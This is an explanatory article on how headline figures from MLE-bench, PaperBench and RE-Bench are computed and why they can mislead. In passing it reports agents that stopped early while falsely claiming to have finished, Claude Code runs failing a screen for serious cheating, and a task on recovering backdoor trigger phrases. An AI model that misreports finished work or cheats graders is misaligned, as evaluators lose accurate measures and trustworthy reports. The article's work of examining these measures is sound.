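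A medal can also be hard to win on an easy task. Xin, Siow and colleagues (2026) calculated in *EurekAgent* how often earlier agents on the public leaderboard had won medals in particular competitions. The rate was 57.0% for detecting cancer in tissue images, 26.2% for Aerial Cactus, and 0.4% both for identifying dog breeds and for a practice competition with tabular data from May 2022. All four are among the 22 competitions that Chan and colleagues rated least complex. An experienced engineer can quickly produce a sensible solution to these, but a solution must be among the best to earn a medal.

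### One set of runs, several headlines

The best agent in the original 2024 tests was OpenAI's o1-preview model with AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle competitions. The agent submitted a file in 98.4% of its attempts and a valid file in 82.8%. It beat the median human team in 29.4% and won a medal in 16.9%. Its success rate could therefore be reported as 83% or 17%, depending on whether success means submitting a valid file or winning a medal.

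The gap between the first two figures comes from files that the grader couldn't score. Chan and colleagues found that agents didn't always use the checking tool, even though the agents' instructions encouraged it. An attempt with an invalid file earns no medal, however good the model behind it is. The medal rate therefore partly measures whether an agent is careful about file formats.

These figures are now out of date, but the choice of headline figure still affects which agent looks best. In *The FM Agent*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared their own system with eight others. The table shows results for five of the nine, as percentages of attempts.

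| Agent and model | Valid submission | Above the human median | Any medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, o1-preview | 82.8 | 29.4 | 16.9 |
| ML-Master, DeepSeek-R1 | 93.3 | 44.9 | 29.3 |
| R&D-Agent, GPT-5 | 53.3 | 40.4 | 35.1 |
| Operand ensemble, mainly GPT-5 | 55.1 | 40.9 | 39.6 |
| FM Agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.9 | 51.6 | 43.6 |

ML-Master beat the median more often than the Operand ensemble, but its medal rate was ten percentage points lower. Although Operand produced no valid file in almost half its attempts, it nearly always won a medal when it beat the median. A company that needs a decent model every time would probably prefer ML-Master, while one that can discard failures and keep the best results would prefer an agent like Operand, which is the kind that medal rate favours.

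### Why medals, and not an average of the scores?

Chan and colleagues wanted results that people could compare with human performance, and a target that would stay difficult for some time. By October 2024, only nine people had won medals in 75 Kaggle competitions, so a perfect score on MLE-bench would match what the most successful competitors had achieved over many years.

Medals also put results from competitions with different metrics on a common scale. FM Agent's raw score was 0.119 for classifying leaves, 3.97 for predicting New York taxi fares and 3,705,196 for predicting volcanic eruptions. These three scores measure error, so lower is better, while in most other competitions higher is better. An average of such raw scores would depend almost entirely on the volcano competition.

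One alternative to medals is a normalised score, which Chan and colleagues used in a side experiment. Their scale ran from the score of the sample submission, a file that shows entrants the required format, to the score needed for gold. On such a scale, 0.9995 in Aerial Cactus would earn almost full marks. Upgini's *MLE-Bench Tabular Leaderboard* also uses normalised scores instead of medals to rank agents on tabular data. The drawback of normalised scores is that an average of, say, 0.9 doesn't show whether the agent ever did as well as a good human team.

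### How high are medal rates now?

Medal rates have risen quickly. Steel.dev's *Coding agent benchmark* lists 77.8% as the best result on the public leaderboard, achieved by Disarray, a system that combines four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026), in *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages*, report 80.0% for their system PRAXIST, which uses deepseek-v4-pro. In the same study, Anthropic's general coding agent, Claude Code, won medals in 73.3% of the competitions using Claude Opus 4.8.

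The agents that produced these numbers didn't all work under the same conditions. In their guidelines for the benchmark, Chan and colleagues recommend running an agent at least three times on each competition and reporting the average with its standard error. They suggest giving the agent 24 hours and one A10, a fairly modest graphics processor, but evaluators may depart from these defaults if they say so.

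PRAXIST and Claude Code ran on the more powerful H100 processors, with up to eight experiments at a time on each task, and had 36 hours for five of the competitions. Each system went through the 75 competitions once. PRAXIST's reported result in each competition is the best of its officially graded attempts, excluding any that failed an integrity check. This gives PRAXIST an advantage over a Kaggle team, which has to choose its final submissions before it knows the private scores. The researchers decline to compare their results with those on the public leaderboard.

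The comparison between PRAXIST and Claude Code is fairer because they shared hardware and a grader, but the gap is small, with 60 medals for PRAXIST and 55 for Claude Code. Five of Claude Code's competitions ended without an accepted score after a screen for serious cheating and counted as no medal. With only one run of each system, this is weak evidence that PRAXIST wins more medals. The difference in cost is much clearer, at about $3,054 for PRAXIST and $38,370 for Claude Code.

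EurekAgent has a still higher medal rate, 85.7%, or six medals in seven competitions. Xin and colleagues selected those seven from the 22 least complex competitions. Their agent made one run at each, could search the web, and received official scores for its candidate solutions as it worked. The five systems listed below it all have medal rates of 71.4%, or five out of seven, so its lead is one medal.

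The original experiments by Chan and colleagues suggest that run conditions don't explain the whole rise in medal rates since 2024. GPT-4o's rate was 8.7% with one graphics processor and 10.2% with two, a difference well within the margin of error, and the agent didn't appear to use the extra hardware. With 100 hours instead of 24, the rate was 11.8%. Counting the best of eight attempts had a larger effect, doubling o1-preview's rate to 34.1%, but that is still less than half of Claude Code's rate.

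The medal rate depends heavily on the scaffold, however. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, 4.4% with a general-purpose scaffold called OpenHands and 0.8% with another called MLAB. OpenHands and MLAB tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes, while AIDE kept prompting the model to improve its score. Some of the progress since 2024 has therefore come from keeping models working on the problem.

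### What wins a medal

Once an agent has a working model, it must usually close most of the remaining gap to a medal through a series of small improvements. *The FM Agent* describes this process in a Kaggle competition outside MLE-bench, where the task is to predict which credit-card customers will fail to pay. The researchers fixed the predictive model and its settings and let the agent change only the features, the quantities that the model receives about each customer. Over 53 rounds, the agent increased the number of features from 1,097 to 1,734, and the score rose from 0.7951 to 0.7981.

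A gain of 0.003 can move a submission up many places on a crowded leaderboard, but a bank might not notice the difference, or might not accept a more complicated model to get it. MLE-bench's grader scores only the predictions. Chan and colleagues check the code for copying, but they don't grade it for clarity, running cost or ease of maintenance. An unwieldy combination of ten models therefore earns the same medal as one simple model with the same score.

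The competition's organisers have also done part of the work already by choosing the question, collecting and documenting the data, and deciding how to measure success. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that real AI research may not start from a clear problem statement, and that working out which data and metric to use is part of the job. MLE-bench does cover other parts, such as preparing large datasets, managing long training runs and finding out why a model performs badly.

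The 2024 MLE-bench paper says that a model able to solve a large fraction of the benchmark could probably carry out many open-ended machine-learning tasks. Agents have now reached that level, so the inference matters more than it did. The inference is fairly convincing for tasks that resemble a competition, where the agent is given a metric and can measure its progress against it. Much of the work of making a training script faster or a model more accurate has this form. The inference is less convincing for deciding which experiment is worth running, because none of the benchmark's competitions require an agent to decide that.

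### How fair is the comparison with people?

For most of its competitions, MLE-bench scores agents on different examples from those used to score the human teams. Kaggle often keeps the answers to its test data secret even after a competition ends. In those cases, Chan and colleagues had to build a new test set from the original training data, usually by setting aside 10% of it. The agents therefore have less data to learn from than the human teams had.

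The MLE-bench paper tests whether the new tests are about as hard as the old ones by checking that the sample submission scores similarly on both. It also confirms that gold-medal submissions give results consistent with the human leaderboard. According to the paper, scores should be comparable "especially on average". This is more reassuring about the overall medal rate than about any one medal.

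Some of the rebuilt test sets are tiny. In a competition to outline structures in images of kidney tissue, the original training set had eight images, and three of them became the new test. The new test for the ancient scrolls is a single sample, taken from a training set of three. With so few samples, one unusual image could decide whether an agent gets a medal. The much larger Aerial Cactus test is also smaller than the original, with roughly 3,300 photographs instead of 4,000, which makes a perfect score slightly easier to reach.

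Agents can also use methods that didn't exist when the human teams competed. Fang and colleagues call the human results outdated because people produced them with different algorithms and computing power. The agents in the original study won medals in competitions that ended between 2013 and 2022 but struggled with later ones. Newer methods may have given them an advantage over the earlier human entrants, but the recent competitions are also often harder.

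The mix of medals supports the same conclusion. In a human competition with 1,000 teams, 12 win gold, 38 silver and 50 bronze. PRAXIST won 49 gold medals, 10 silver and 1 bronze, and o1-preview also won more gold than silver and bronze together. If agents were only as good as strong human entrants, more of their results would probably earn silver or bronze. An agent with better tools than anyone had during the original competition may pass all three cutoffs at once, especially where the cutoffs are almost the same. In Aerial Cactus, no one can win silver or bronze, because any score high enough for bronze is also high enough for gold.

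Another possible advantage is that a model may have been trained on the methods that winners often publish. Chan and colleagues tested whether this kind of familiarity helped GPT-4o. They measured how well it could predict the text of each competition's page and most popular discussion posts, as an estimate of its familiarity with the competition, and found no link between familiarity and performance. They also rewrote all 75 descriptions to make the competitions harder to recognise. GPT-4o's medal rate was 8.4% with the new descriptions and 8.5% with the originals. These results are good evidence about GPT-4o, but Chan and colleagues say there is no guarantee that they will hold for later models.

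Some differences favor the human teams. They often had weeks or months to work on a competition, and those who submitted regularly could see from the public leaderboard whether an idea had worked. Under the default rules, an agent has one day and has to judge its own progress. These differences may partly offset the agents' advantages, but nobody has measured the net effect, and it has probably changed as evaluators have given agents more computing power and feedback.

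Some of the 75 competitions never awarded medals. Chan and colleagues apply the same cutoffs to them so that every competition counts towards the total. People may have put less effort into a competition with no medal at stake, which would make a high place easier to get.

All this makes it risky to translate an agent's medals into a human rank. Kaggle requires five gold medals for its highest title, Grandmaster, and o1-preview averaged seven on each pass through the benchmark. Chan and colleagues mention this comparison but immediately qualify it, citing the competitions without medals, the altered datasets and grading, and the agents' newer technology. PRAXIST won almost ten times as many gold medals as a Grandmaster needs, but it also had the advantage of choosing its best attempt after the grader had scored them.

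## What does a replication score on PaperBench show?

A PaperBench submission includes code, experiments and results, so it is closer to a research project than the single file of predictions that can earn a medal on MLE-bench. Its replication score is based on a rubric of 69 to 1,963 requirements, depending on the paper. Two submissions with the same score may have met very different requirements, and an agent can score above 50% without replicating any of the paper's findings.

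### From a paper to a fresh run

Starace and colleagues chose 20 papers from those selected for a talk or a "spotlight" at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. They left out purely theoretical papers and any whose experiments needed several machines, data collected from people, or a closed model such as GPT-4. They estimate that an expert would need at least several days to replicate one of the 20.

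The agent receives the paper and an addendum, in which the paper's authors clear up ambiguities and mark some parts as out of scope. It can search the web but can't use the authors' code or anyone else's replication, and the few runs that broke this rule scored 0. The agent doesn't see the rubric, so it has to work out from the paper what a full replication would include.

Every submission needs a script that runs all the experiments. Without one, it can earn credit only for its code. When the agent has finished, the evaluators copy its work to a new machine with one A10 graphics processor and run the script. Starace and colleagues allowed 12 hours for this step, but the agents' scripts ran for only 5.5 minutes on average. That is very short for papers of this kind and suggests that most agents had set up only a small part of the experiments.

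### The rubric tree

Each rubric starts with a single requirement, that the submission reproduces the paper. The rubric's writers split this into narrower and narrower requirements until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. These final requirements are called leaves. In the rubric for a reinforcement learning paper, one branch goes from the paper's methods to its model, then to one network in the model, and ends in a leaf about how that network handles its input. The leaf requires the code to rescale the reward to between 0 and 1, multiply it by 32 and round it down. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total, and the judge marks each leaf 1 or 0.

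Every requirement has a weight that reflects its importance relative to the others under the same parent, however hard or easy it is to meet. A parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores. If the children have scores s₁ to sₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, then:

parent's score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Repeating this calculation from the leaves up to the root gives the replication score. If a leaf has a third of the weight under its parent, and the parent has half the weight of the whole rubric, the leaf is worth a sixth of the marks. Two neighbouring branches with equal weights therefore count equally, even if one has 500 leaves and the other has five.

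The leaves come in three types.

| Type of leaf | What the judge checks | Main evidence | Number of leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code written | The source code contains a correct implementation | Source code | 3,674 |
| Code executed | The script ran this step successfully | Source code and the log of the fresh run | 4,076 |
| Result matched | The outcome agrees with the paper | The log and the files that the fresh run produced | 566 |

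One of the 20 papers proposes ways to forecast which examples a language model will start getting wrong after an update. A code leaf in its rubric requires code that generates a model's predictions on test data and grades them. An execution leaf requires that the script tested a simplified forecasting method in every experimental setup and recorded the scores. A result leaf requires those scores to show, as the paper found, that the simplification makes the forecasts worse, but it doesn't require them to match the paper's numbers.

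A rubric could consist of result leaves alone, since replication means matching the results, but then scores wouldn't rise step by step as agents improve. Code leaves alone would also be enough in principle, because fully correct code produces the right results when someone runs it, but nobody can reliably tell from reading a large codebase that all of it is correct.

### How to score 61% and replicate nothing

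Suppose a paper has three results, with rubric weights of 3, 2 and 1. Each result has one leaf of each type, all equally weighted. An agent writes correct code for all three results and runs it successfully for the first two, but none of its numbers match the paper's.

| Result | Weight | Code written | Code executed | Result matched | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
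| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

The replication score is (3 × 2/3 + 2 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3) / 6 = 11/18, or 61%. A second agent spends all its time on result A and replicates it fully. It has reproduced the paper's most important finding, and it scores 3/6, or 50%.

Real rubrics don't weight the three types equally, but published scores give a rough idea of the balance. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o earned 7.7% of the available credit on code leaves, almost nothing on the other two types, and 4.1% overall. Code leaves must therefore carry roughly half of the total weight, though the share varies by paper. An agent that wrote perfect code but never ran it could score about half the total credit.

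### How the language-model judge works

Starace and colleagues used o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, as their judge. It grades one leaf at a time, using the paper, the addendum and the relevant files. If the submission is too long for its context window, the model first ranks the files by relevance and receives only the top ten. It then describes what a correct solution would look like, compares the submission with that description and gives a verdict. Grading costs about $66 per submission, compared with roughly $1,200 for an expert working 12 hours at $100 an hour.

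To test the judge, the researchers graded partial replications of five papers by hand and treated the human verdicts as correct. Four of the papers came from PaperBench and one from a development set. They measured the judge's performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the judge's passes that the human graders also passed. Recall is the share of the human graders' passes that the judge also passed. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high.

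o3-mini had an F1 of 0.83, where 1 is perfect and random verdicts scored 0.49. Its accuracy was also 0.83, so it disagreed with the human graders on about one leaf in six. The larger model o1 did hardly any better, with an F1 of 0.84, and cost $830 per submission.

An error rate of one in six sounds alarming, but its effect on the total depends on the direction of the errors. On a rubric with 100 equally weighted leaves, independent errors at that rate would typically scatter the score by about four points. In an average over 20 such papers, the scatter would be less than one point. Bias doesn't average out in this way. Suppose that a submission truly meets a share p of the requirements, and that the judge passes a share a of the unmet ones and fails a share b of the met ones. The expected score is then:

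p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

If a and b are both one in six, a submission that deserves 20% gets 30%, and one that deserves 80% gets 70%. Even a judge that makes both kinds of error at the same rate would score weak agents too high and strong ones too low.

The actual judge can't have been that lenient with weak submissions. When Starace and colleagues tested o3-mini as an agent, its submissions scored 2.6% on average, so the judge passed at most about 3% of what was missing from them. Missing code is easy to notice, but a judge is more likely to make mistakes when a submission contains something plausible for every requirement, as a stronger agent's work usually does. The 2025 test is therefore weaker evidence of how well a judge grades today's submissions.

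The judge was also better at grading some types of leaf than others. Its F1 was 0.94 for matched results, 0.82 for execution and 0.72 for code, which carries about half of the weight.

### How far can rubric judges be trusted?

Some disagreement is normal even among people. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, had two experts check the same answers against the same rubrics, and their verdicts agreed with an F1 of 0.81. The judges o4-mini and GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts about equally well, at 0.80. These scores make 0.83 look less low, although F1 scores from different tasks aren't strictly comparable.

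Newer models probably make better judges than o3-mini did. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 individual requirements that humans had also judged. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of two rates: the share of met requirements a judge correctly identifies and the share of unmet ones. On coding agents' work, the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4%, and the human annotators scored 90.5% against the final agreed verdicts. The researchers had removed ambiguous requirements, so a judge may do worse on a rubric that still contains them.

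Progress has been even faster in a related task, finding errors in research papers. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) found in *Verifying the Verifiers* that the best models' recall, the share of errors they caught in public policy studies, rose from around 30% to 99% in about 18 months. This doesn't show how well the same models would judge whether machine-learning code is correct.

The judging task in *SA-Bench* (2026) is closer to PaperBench's. A GPT-5.5 judge searches an agent's code for each claim in a research paper and grades the match on a five-step scale. It gave the same grade as a human checker for about 87% of 200 sampled claims. Most disagreements were about whether the core of a method was incomplete or missing. A PaperBench judge has to make a similar decision on many code leaves, but can only answer yes or no.

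Peng and colleagues read the judges' explanations and found two common mistakes. Judges sometimes accepted partial evidence as full compliance, and they sometimes added conditions that the rubric didn't contain. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding work, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more lenient. These judges had similar overall accuracy, but on average only about a fifth of their errors overlapped.

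Changing the judge can therefore change the scores even when the agents stay the same. In *MLIRBench* (2026), a benchmark on compiler code, the researchers had two judges grade the same 900 answers from nine models. The second judge's scores were between 1.2 and 6.7 points higher, depending on the model. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) recommends that anyone who publishes a score from a language-model judge name the judge and the grading protocol.

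Running the same judge again won't reveal this kind of bias. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same verdict in all five runs on 99.2% of 510 requirements. Agreement between different models was lower, with a kappa of 0.75 for one pair and 0.84 for another (kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement). Peng and colleagues found that taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts helped, but the benefit levelled off at three to five votes. More votes can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

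They also found that every judge they tested became less accurate, often by more than ten points, when a single request contained four or five requirements about coding work. PaperBench avoids this problem by grading each leaf separately, though that is expensive. Starace and colleagues tried merging the lower branches of one rubric so that the judge graded whole groups of requirements together. This cut the cost tenfold and barely changed the total score, but they saw the method fail in other cases.

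Judges are particularly weak at detecting code that looks right but doesn't run. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), the share of invalid code among one model's answers rose from 0.4% to 66.9% between two runs, while the judge's score fell by less than three points. That judge graded short answers, not research projects, so the effect may differ in size on PaperBench. The result still supports the decision to run PaperBench submissions on a fresh machine, where broken code at least loses the marks for execution and results.

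### Agents and people in 2025

In the main experiment by Starace and colleagues, the agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average replication score, 21.0%. o1 came second with 13.2%, and the other four models scored 6% or less. Every model except Claude often stopped early, claiming that it had finished or had met a problem it couldn't solve. A second scaffold removed the option of stopping and prompted the model to work one step at a time. With this scaffold, o1's score rose to 24.4% and Claude's fell to 16.1%.

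Scores also varied widely between attempts. On one paper, o3-mini with the second scaffold scored 68%, 54% and 14% in three attempts under the same conditions. Averaging over 20 papers and several attempts removes much of this variation, but a single score on one paper shows very little.

For comparison, the researchers recruited eight people who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning, and collected three attempts at each of four papers. Participants worked on the papers they felt most confident about and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. After a week, only the best attempt at each paper continued. On the three papers where that attempt lasted 48 hours, people scored 41.4% and o1 scored 26.6%. o1 was ahead at first, but its score hardly rose after the first hour, and people overtook it after about 24 hours. The human figure comes from the best of three attempts, while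 the o1 figure is an average over repeated runs, so the comparison somewhat favours people.

The scores for each type of leaf show more clearly what these percentages stand for.

| Type of leaf | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 papers | o1 with 36 hours, 20 papers | Best human attempts, 3 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code written | 35.4% | 42.4% | 72.4% |
| Code executed | 1.8% | 7.4% | 20.4% |
| Result matched | 0.7% | 1.4% | 8.9% |
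| Replication score | 21.0% | 26.0% | 41.4% |

Nearly all of Claude's credit came from code that the judge read and found correct. Execution and result leaves carry about half of the weight, but Claude earned less than 2% on each, so together they contributed less than one of its 21 points. The best human attempts scored higher, at 41.4%, but they too matched less than a tenth of the results by weight, so their score doesn't mean that people replicated 41% of the findings.

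### Current scores

Agents have improved a great deal since then, but much of the recent evidence comes from PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper variant that skips the fresh run and grades only the code leaves. Starace and colleagues offered it only as a rough first indication, because o1's scores on it were weakly correlated with its scores on the full benchmark.

In August 2026 Qwen, Alibaba's model team, published scores of 93.0% for its own Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 88.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. The results table labels these scores "PaperBench", but according to a note underneath, they are Code-Dev scores with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. The closest 2025 comparison is therefore o1's Code-Dev score of 43.4%, not the 21.0% from the full benchmark, and even that comparison is loose because the judge and the scaffold were different. The scores are still strong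 evidence that agents now write most of the code these papers require, although the judge assessed the code only by reading it.

At least one research paper has also mixed scores from the two versions. *ReproAgent* (2026) reports a Code-Dev score of 73.7% for a specialised system built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and compares it with 19.8% for the basic agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But 19.8% is the average of that agent's per-paper scores for full replication, from 2025. (Starace and colleagues give a slightly higher headline score of 21.0% for the same agent.) The older agent scored 35.4% on code leaves alone. The improvement is closer to 38 points than to the 54 that *ReproAgent* reports, and some of it comes from the newer model.

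*PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on whole replications, though in other sciences. It applies a similar weighted rubric to 93 papers in fields such as chemistry, photonics and robotics, and gives credit only for evidence that a fresh run produces. GPT-6 Astra had the best average score, 59.1%, and exceeded the 90% threshold for a full reproduction on 13 papers. For 71 of the papers, none of the ten agents managed a full reproduction. On average, agents earned 63% of the marks for building the scientific model and 62% for running it, but 43% for showing that the results support the paper's claim.

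The tasks and the judge differ from PaperBench's, and the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the ten agents tested. But agents again earned most of their credit before the final result, as Starace and colleagues saw in 2025. The pattern was extreme in the physics benchmark also called *PRBench* (2026), where the best agent scored 34% overall and no agent got from the paper to the correct numbers on any task.

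### The case for and against partial credit

The replication score rewards breadth. In the invented example, the agent that did some work on all three results scored 61%, while the one that finished the most important result scored 50%. The score also rewards components that a judge can find in a file, such as a correctly implemented network or a log entry for a completed run. It may take a researcher days to notice a suspicious result and trace the cause, but an agent that does the same gets credit only for any requirements it then meets.

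Partial credit is useful when few agents can finish a task, because it still distinguishes between them. In *PAPERBENCHX*, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 each fully reproduced 7 of the 93 papers, but their average scores ranged from 52.5% down to 40.8%. They would have tied under a pass-or-fail criterion, and every agent in the physics benchmark would have scored 0. An evaluator who wants early warning of a growing ability needs a measure that rises before agents can finish whole tasks.

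Partial credit also makes the score less sensitive to grading errors. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 5% of the requirements that a submission meets, independently of one another. A perfect replication would lose about five points. If success meant passing every requirement on a list of 100, the same replication would succeed less than 1% of the time. Starace and colleagues don't expect even a paper's original code to earn full marks, since it is often incomplete or contains bugs.

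An incomplete replication can still save a researcher time, for example by providing correct code for an experiment the agent didn't manage to run. How much time it saves depends on what is missing. The rubric's weights don't measure this, because they reflect each requirement's importance rather than the effort needed to complete it.

The main argument against partial credit is that the parts of an experiment depend on one another, but the formula only adds up their marks. An error in loading the data can invalidate every result that follows. The agent loses the marks for that step and probably for the results, but it keeps the marks for all the correct code in between. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics don't specify which requirements depend on which others, and suggest that future rubrics could.

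*PAPERBENCHX* shows that agents can score well on parts of a replication without fully reproducing the paper. In 304 attempts, agents earned at least 80% of the marks for both modelling and execution, but only 53 of those attempts (17%) counted as full reproductions. That is twice the rate for all attempts, so marks for modelling and execution are somewhat useful for predicting full reproduction. On a paper about coupling light into a chip, GPT-6 Astra earned full marks for execution but 42% for validation.

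This objection matters more as agents improve. When the best agent scored 21%, it clearly couldn't replicate a paper, and partial credit helped to show how far it had got. An agent that scores 70% might have fully replicated most of the findings, or it might have written all the code and confirmed almost nothing. The judge grades each leaf separately, so evaluators can distinguish these cases without further grading by publishing the score for each type of leaf, as Starace and colleagues did. Code-Dev omits the most informative of these grades because it doesn't involve running the code.

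## What does a normalised score on RE-Bench show?

In each RE-Bench task, the agent receives a working solution and has to improve it. A script measures the result as a single number, with no rubric or pass mark. Evaluators then normalise that number so that the starting solution scores 0 and the reference solution scores 1.

### The seven tasks

Kwa and colleagues group the tasks by whether the agent has to improve a program's running time, a language model's loss, or a success rate. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

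| Task | What the agent has to do | What the script measures |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model, without changing what the script does | Logarithm of the running time |
| Optimize a Kernel | Write fast code for a graphics processor that computes running totals | Logarithm of the running time on 100 billion inputs |
| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model whose internal word representations are scrambled | log(loss − 1.5) |
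| Scaling Law Experiment | Use small training runs to predict the best settings for a run over 50 times larger | Loss with the chosen settings, plus the error in the agent's prediction of that loss |
| Restricted Architecture MLM | Build a text-prediction model without division, exponentiation and many other standard operations | log(loss − 1.5) |
| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Turn the small, old model GPT-2 into a good chatbot | Share of comparisons it wins against two other versions of GPT-2, with another language model as judge |
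| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Get GPT-3.5 to solve contest problems in the programming language Rust | Share of 175 unseen problems solved |

All the RE-Bench tasks except the kernel task involve language models. In *MLRC-Bench*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) consider this range too narrow for a benchmark of research ability.

The agent can usually run the scoring script while it works. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly changes its code and runs the evaluation. The Scaling Law Experiment is an exception because the agent must commit to a prediction without seeing its score. The people who attempted RE-Bench tasks for METR worked in a similar way, with eight hours to get the best score they could and permission to use AI tools.

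### From a measurement to a score

The formula compares the agent's improvement with the improvement in the reference solution:

normalised score = (agent's score − starting score) / (reference score − starting score)

Suppose the starting solution in the Rust task solved 5% of the problems and the reference solution solved 15%. An agent that reached 10% would score 0.5 because it had covered half the distance. At 20% it would score 1.5, and at 3% it would score −0.2 because it had made the solution worse. The formula also works for running time and loss, where lower is better, because both differences then change sign.

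A score of 0 can mean the agent didn't change the starting solution, or that it worked for hours without improving it. A score of 1 means the agent's solution matches the reference solution on this one measure. The agent may have used a different method, and much better solutions may exist.

In February 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reported an average "human-normalised" score of 1.27 for that model, compared with 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. These scores compare the agent's result on each task with one human-written solution. An average of 1.27 means that the agent's improvements, measured in each task's own unit, were on average 27% larger than those in the reference solutions, not that the model is 27% better than a typical human researcher.

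### Seconds or logarithms of seconds?

The unit affects the score more than one might expect. In an invented speed task, the starting program takes 100 seconds and the reference program takes 10. The table gives the normalised score for several running times, calculated first from the seconds and then from their logarithm.

| Running time | Score on plain time | Score on log time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds (start) | 0 | 0 |
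| 50 seconds | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| 20 seconds | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| 10 seconds (reference) | 1 | 1 |
| 5 seconds | 1.06 | 1.30 |
| 1 second | 1.10 | 2.00 |

The program that takes 5 seconds scores (5 − 100) / (10 − 100) = 1.06 on plain time. On log time it scores (log 5 − log 100) / (log 10 − log 100) = 1.30, in any base.

If the score is based on plain running time, the first improvements earn most of the credit. An agent that halves the running time gets more than halfway to the reference score, and even a program that took no time at all would score only 1.11. If the score is based on the logarithm of running time, every halving adds 0.30, whether from 100 seconds to 50 or from 10 to 5, and the score has no upper limit.

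Scoring by either plain time or log time can be reasonable. A company that has to run the program a fixed number of times saves ten times as many seconds from the first of those halvings as from the second, so plain time better reflects what it pays. Log time fits better if the company wants to get as much work as possible out of the same computer, because each halving doubles the output. Log time also suits a benchmark for strong agents, because it still separates them after they have passed the reference.

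Google DeepMind reports that, on RE-Bench's Optimize LLM Foundry task, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the reference solution. The model card describes this as double the human-normalised baseline score. The agent's script is twice as fast as the reference, but its normalised score is 1.60 on log time, the unit RE-Bench uses for this task, and would be 1.23 on plain time.

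In two of the loss tasks, the script subtracts 1.5 from the loss before taking the logarithm. Loss can't fall to zero because nobody can predict text perfectly, and 1.5 is presumably slightly below what a very good model could reach. The credit for an improvement depends on the proportion by which it reduces the distance to 1.5. Lowering the loss from 5.5 to 3.5 earns the same credit as lowering it from 2.5 to 2.0, because both halve that distance, even though the first reduction is four times as large.

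*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scale for its 20 machine-learning research tasks. It takes the logarithm of the distance between a result and the best possible one, so that raising accuracy from 90% to 99% counts as much as raising it from 99% to 99.9%. Each step removes nine-tenths of the remaining errors. On a linear scale, the second step would count for a tenth as much as the first, although it may well be harder.

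### The reference sets the scale

The people who write a reference solution decide how much improvement a score of 1 stands for. Suppose the reference program in the invented speed task took 25 seconds instead of 10 because its author had stopped earlier. An agent's 5-second program would then score 2.16 on log time instead of 1.30. If the author had kept going and reached 2 seconds, the same program would score 0.77. A high score alone therefore doesn't show whether the agent was excellent or the reference was weak.

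Other benchmarks use the same formula with different fixed points. MLRC-Bench takes seven tasks from competitions at machine-learning conferences, such as predicting rainfall from satellite data. Zhang and colleagues give the competition's baseline solution a score of 0 and the winning human entry a score of 100. They tested five models from early 2025 or before, and the best closed 9.3% of the gap between the two on average.

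AIRS-Bench uses the best published result as the upper point of its scale. The best agent that Lupidi and colleagues tested averaged a normalised score of 0.40, though the models were already old at publication. Agents beat the published result on four of the 20 tasks in at least one run.

| Benchmark | What scores 0 | What scores 1 |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | The working solution that the agent starts from | A reference solution that people wrote |
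| MLRC-Bench | The competition's baseline solution | The best human entry (reported as 100) |
| AIRS-Bench | The worst result from any agent tested | The best published result |

How high a standard the best published result sets depends on how hard anyone has tried to get a good score. One of the four tasks is to forecast figures in a dataset about ride-sharing. The published result came from a general forecasting model that its developers had not trained on this dataset, and the agent beat it by training a model specifically for the data. Another task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The published result, 90.5% accuracy, came from training a single language model in the usual way. The agent trained two and combined their answers, which raised accuracy to 93.1%. These are useful improvements, but they are weak evidence that an agent can outdo researchers who are trying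 to get the highest possible score on the same data.

The upper point can mean different things even within one benchmark. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of 26 engineering tasks, uses an exact answer for some tasks and an estimated physical or engineering limit for others. Elsewhere, a score of 1 stands for the best known result plus a margin, a reference solution, or a target chosen by the task's authors. An agent might easily beat a cautious target but cannot beat an exact answer.

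A normalised score also depends on the lower point, which is the starting solution's score. In one MLRC-Bench task, the agent has to recover hidden trigger phrases that make a language model misbehave. Zhang and colleagues point out that the baseline for this task does little better than guessing, which makes it easier to improve on. A RE-Bench agent can likewise gain a lot by fixing an obvious inefficiency in the starting solution, if there is one.

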